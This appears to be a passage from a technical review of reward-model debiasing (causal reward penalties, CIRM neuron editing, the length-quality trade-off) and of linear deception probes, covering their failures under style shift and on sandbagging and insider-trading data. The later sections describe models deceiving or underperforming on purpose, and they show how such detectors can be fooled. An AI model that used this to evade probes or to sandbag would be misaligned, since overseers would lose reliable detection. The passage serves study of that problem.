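This measure exaggerates small changes, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. If all answers had the same chance of containing the phrase, the fall from 92.67% to 19.78% would correspond to that chance falling from 99.8% to 96.8%. Questions probably differ, so the true change could be much larger, but its size can't be determined from the table. In these prompts the user's suggestion is correct, so the experiment tests a verbal habit more than a willingness to endorse false beliefs.

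The conditional version probably did better because the experimenters decided where to plant the phrase based on which answer was chosen, so the label caused the nuisance. As in Veitch and colleagues' anti-causal case, a good scorer then violates marginal independence. It gives higher scores on average to answers with the phrase, because 80% of them are chosen.

The unconditional version is sometimes the better choice. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, treating the topics mentioned in a review as the nuisance. The conditional penalty reduced the average bias score from about 18 to 6 (zero is ideal), but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74% to 58%. The unconditional penalty reduced bias only to 12 but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy from 70% to about 98%. This task should be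 easy for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the baseline model was probably poorly trained.

Wang and colleagues report their length results as plots, in which both versions generally achieved higher win rates than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty. In a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the unconditional version roughly halved the average effect of these attributes on the policy's decisions, from 0.121 to 0.058.

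Li and colleagues tested policies trained from Llama-3.1 8B on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The average score was 62.83 for the baseline, 63.92 for the best rival method and 66.20 with their penalty. About three quarters of the gain over the baseline came from one trivia benchmark, where the score rose from 32.64 to 55.86, while a reading test score fell by 4.5 points. In a separate test, average answer length fell from 754 to 679 tokens, and a judge model rated the new answers above the baseline's 54.3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a better policy with less padding, though the benchmark average overstates how broad the improvement was.

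CausalRM has the clearest results on correctness because it was tested on mathematical problems, whose answers a program can check. Policies trained with it solved 74.0% of the problems from familiar sources, compared with 67.8% for an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, the next-best method. On problems from other sources, the figures were 89.6%, 83.1% and 88.5%. Policies trained with InfoRM solved 48.0% of the problems from familiar sources, apparently because they often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. InfoRM had resisted the planted phrase fairly well in dialogue, so passing one test of sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful.

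### Changing neurons instead of the loss

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit a finished reward model while it scores answers. Their method, CIRM, covers five nuisances: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It works in three steps:

1. Run 500 validation examples through the reward model and compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and each nuisance.
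2. For each nuisance, select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations.
3. When scoring a new answer, replace these neurons' activations with their median values from the validation examples.

The method requires no retraining and edits fewer than 2% of the neurons, most of them in early layers. A program can measure all five nuisances.

Shinoda and colleagues tested the edit on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. It hardly changed FsfairX's sensitivity to length. When the shorter answer was better, FsfairX ranked the pair correctly 77.93% of the time before the edit and 78.02% after it. This may be because the search for the best settings selected only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons.

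The edited reward models still led to better language models. Shinoda and colleagues used them to label preference data and trained two language models on that data. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose in all four combinations of reward model and language model. With FsfairX and Llama-3 8B, for example, it rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, although the answers became only 1% shorter. The ordinary win rate rose in three of the four combinations. The improvement might come from reduced sensitivity to the other four nuisances or from a general effect of the edit, but evidently not from a large drop in sensitivity to length.

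### When longer answers really are better

All these methods assume the designer wants the score to ignore the nuisance, but length is only partly a nuisance. An answer may be long because it repeats itself or because it covers an important exception.

A simple model shows the cost of ignoring length altogether. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length and $q$ its true quality, both standardised, with

$$q=\rho\,\ell+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u .$$

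Here $u$ is the part of quality that is independent of length, and both $\ell$ and $u$ follow a standard normal distribution. Among all scores that are independent of length, $u$ has the highest correlation with quality, $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A score whose correlation with quality is $c$, and which is jointly normal with it, ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(c)/\pi$. The results are:

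| Correlation between length and quality | Length alone | Best length-independent score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 70.5% | 100% |

If length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, a reward model made fully invariant to length ranks one pair in six wrongly, even if it could have judged quality perfectly. The conditional version of causal rewards still penalises a correct scorer, because longer answers are better on average even among the chosen ones. DIR has the same problem if the chosen answer tends to win by a wider margin when it is longer.

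Shinoda and colleagues' comparisons show a similar trade-off in real reward models. Their benchmark has an easy split, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and a hard split, where the worse answer does. They compared their edit with two corrections for length. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. The other uses locally weighted regression to estimate how the average score changes with length and subtracts the whole trend, which assumes that none of the trend reflects quality.

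| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed deduction | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

For FsfairX, the regression gains 30 points on the hard split and loses 29 on the easy one. The corrected model is more accurate when the *less* elaborate answer is better, so the correction has reversed the bias. For GRM, the same correction makes accuracy almost equal on the two splits and slightly raises it overall. This is close to what an invariance method should achieve, but accuracy on the easy split still falls by 17 points. Almost none of these changes would be visible in overall accuracy.

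The choice of measure also affects which policy looks better. Training Llama-3 8B using GRM with the fixed deduction made answers 28% shorter. The length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, while the ordinary win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. The length-controlled rate is the better guide if the judge overrates long answers, but the ordinary rate is better if the shorter answers left out something useful.

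A narrower definition of the nuisance avoids part of the conflict. A designer could require the score to stay the same when an answer gains only padding, but let it change when the answer gains information. This would need pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. Without such pairs, a moderate $\lambda$ is safer than full invariance. The designer can check accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter.

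### Deception probes and writing style

Writing style causes a similar problem for deception probes, which are linear probes that use a language model's activations to estimate whether the text it produced is deceptive. Here deception is the label and style is the nuisance.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 3, a family of open Google models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset contains factual questions that the model answered either honestly or under instruction to answer falsely. On new examples in the same neutral style, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 (0.5 is chance).

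Kumar then tested the probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight other styles. The average AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.759 and was lowest for the largest model. Kumar argues that the neutral training data let the probe rely on small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow instructions about style more faithfully, so these differences disappear.

Training on varied styles largely solved the problem. Kumar added training examples in four of the eight styles and tested the probes on the other four. Average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

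The added styles explain only part of the improvement. In the same experiment, probes trained without them already reached 0.916 and 0.921 on the unseen styles. The largest model's probe had reached only 0.485 in the first test, and Kumar attributes the difference to reading the activations at another layer. The choice of layer may therefore have mattered more than the extra styles, which added about 0.06.

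It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they did real lies. They may be detecting the instruction to deceive, which all the main datasets in the study use to create deception.

### What this implies for penalties on a single direction

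Kumar also tested whether one direction in the activations carries the whole signal. Probes restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80. With the first five components, it rose to between 0.91 and 0.99.

A single direction may still be enough for one dataset. The direction of greatest variation need not be the most informative one, and an ordinary linear probe, which also scores examples along a single direction (its weight vector), reached 0.998. Testing probes on other kinds of deception gives better evidence, because a direction that works for one kind can be useless or misleading for another. For the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.46 on deceptive role-play and 0.15 on statements that contradicted the model's beliefs.

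Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in Llama-3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets, including false reports about insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests, known as sandbagging. They then looked for a small set of principal components on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer well:

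| Components available to the probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen using labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model chose components from descriptions of the role-play examples that activated each one most and least, without access to target data. The last row is an upper bound, since a designer who already had labelled target data could train on them directly. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full representation. Yoo and Skapars suggest that these components mostly encode surface features of the role-play data. Their results cover one layer of one model.

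Both studies suggest that penalising a single style direction would leave much of the dependence on style. Suppose style changes move the activations equally along ten perpendicular directions and the probe weights them equally. Removing one direction lowers the average squared change in the probe's score by 10%, so the typical change is still 95% as large. Rajput's coverage theorem supports the same conclusion for linear models.

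Penalising more directions has its own risk, since some of them may also carry part of the deception signal.

A designer could instead penalise differences between the probe's scores for the same answer in different styles. This paired penalty covers all the directions in which the recorded styles differ. Training on varied styles has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Both approaches depend on how well the styles in the training data represent those the probe will be used on later.
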